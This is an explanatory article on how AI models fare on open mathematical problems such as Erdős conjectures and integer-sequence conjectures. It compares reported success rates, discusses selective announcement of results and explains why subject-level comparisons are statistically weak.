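A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which every two rows are orthogonal. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by 4, but they knew of none for size 668 or eleven other sizes below 2,000. Alpöge and two colleagues found matrices of all twelve sizes with Claude's help. Finding such a matrix means constructing an object that meets thousands of conditions, which resembles what was hard for models in olympiad combinatorics. But a computer can check each candidate quickly, which makes a long search practical.

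Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this using algebraic number theory, so the problem doesn't fit neatly into geometry alone.

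Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the method as coming from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem. Models can therefore sometimes connect known ideas from distant parts of the literature, which complicates the idea that distance from known work limits them.

Language models have also solved less famous problems. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an amateur, pasted a problem about a generalisation of prime numbers into GPT-5.4 Pro and got a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao helps maintain a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the wiki has more entries for formalising proofs, for joint work by people and AI, and for literature searches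 than for AI working alone.

### Why successes don't give an accuracy rate

A list of solved problems shows what models can do, but not how often they succeed. As with the raw counts of wrong answers on MATH, a subject can have the most entries just because it has more problems.

Number theory and combinatorics have many open problems that are easy to state. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. More than half of the statements are in number theory or combinatorics, and only 180 are in algebraic geometry. This is partly because the library draws heavily on the problems of Erdős, who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics.

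People also choose which results to publicise. In a 2026 lecture quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tao said that "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that developers often don't reveal how many attempts they made, what these cost or how much mathematicians helped. If a company runs a model on a thousand problems and announces only the ten it solves, nobody outside the company can calculate the model's success rate in any subject.

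### Attempts that count their failures

A few studies report how many problems the models tried. The table puts them side by side.

| System | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia (Google) | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 5 | 0.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus (Google) | 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 | 8.9% |
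| Claude Opus 4.8 | the same 492 | 147 | 29.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 of the 492, chosen at random | 44 | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 Erdős conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | the same 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

The first row comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, tried all 700 problems in December 2025, and its own checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could judge 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant, often because of an ambiguous definition or a mistake in the written problem.

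That left 13, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. A remark in a 1981 paper answered one of the eight, but its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Three of the five apparently new results solve only part of a problem. According to the team's experts, none of the five would make a research paper on its own, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

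*From Solvers to Research* points out that 13 in 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 successes include solutions found in the literature. Some of the 700 problems were also not truly open.

AlphaProof Nexus searches for proofs in Lean. Its two rows come from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Some of its nine Erdős statements were parts or variants of a problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

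*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested ordinary language models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The models had a few simple tools, including Lean, and a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. They had to prove each conjecture or its negation, and a checker verified every proof. Claude Opus 4.8 solved over three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus had. In a separate test on 100 of the conjectures, with a $200 budget for each, Claude Fable 5 solved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43. A tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points.

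Adamczewski also let models search 476,000 mathematics papers, which did not raise their scores. This is only weak evidence that models struggle far from the literature for reasons other than being unable to look things up, because mathematicians have probably written little about most of these conjectures. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequence.

Adamczewski and Bloom used much the same method on problems that mathematicians care about. Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, picked the 68 conjectures in advance from 652 open problems. Solving any of them should merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a spending limit of $300.

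Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, although both had solved more than 40% of the sample of integer sequence conjectures. Both tests required Lean proofs, and many conjectures in each are about whole numbers, so subject explains little of the difference. The main difference is that people judge the Erdős conjectures to be harder, and many remain unsolved after decades of work. Some also depend on theorems that Lean's library lacks, so their proofs take longer to write. Some of the integer sequence conjectures may be easy only because of mistakes in their formal statements.

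According to Liu, the internal model behind OpenAI's October 2026 release attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. Counting each family as one solved problem gives a rough success rate of 9%. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

### Number theory and combinatorics among the Erdős conjectures

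Adamczewski and Bloom list all 68 conjectures, including those that were not solved, so success can be compared across subjects. The table groups the conjectures by subject. The last column adds further attempts by GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets.

| Subject | Conjectures | Solved in the standard run | Solved in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Combinatorics, including graph theory | 22 | 1 | 3 |
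| Geometry | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One of the number theory successes is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing sets in which the largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

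In combinatorics, GPT-6 Astra solved a problem about infinite networks that are almost two-colourable. In such a network, removing a few links from any finite part makes it possible to colour that part's points with two colours so that linked points differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could need infinitely many colours, however few links had to be removed. The model proved that three colours are enough if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part. It solved the problem in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments.

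Combinatorics has the higher success rate, at 3 in 22 compared with 2 in 35, which is the opposite of the contest pattern. The difference could easily be due to chance. If GPT-6 Astra's five successes had fallen at random among the 57 conjectures in these two subjects, at least three would have been in combinatorics about 29% of the time.

The sorting by subject is also debatable, because seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets in which all sums of two members are different), which mathematicians study in both subjects. The total of 68 also overstates the number of separate problems, because three of the geometry conjectures are different possible answers to one question, and at most one can be true.

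Comparing subjects reliably would require many more problems. If a system solves 3% of the problems in one subject and 6% in another, a test needs about 750 problems in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bloom had only 652 open problems to choose from in total.
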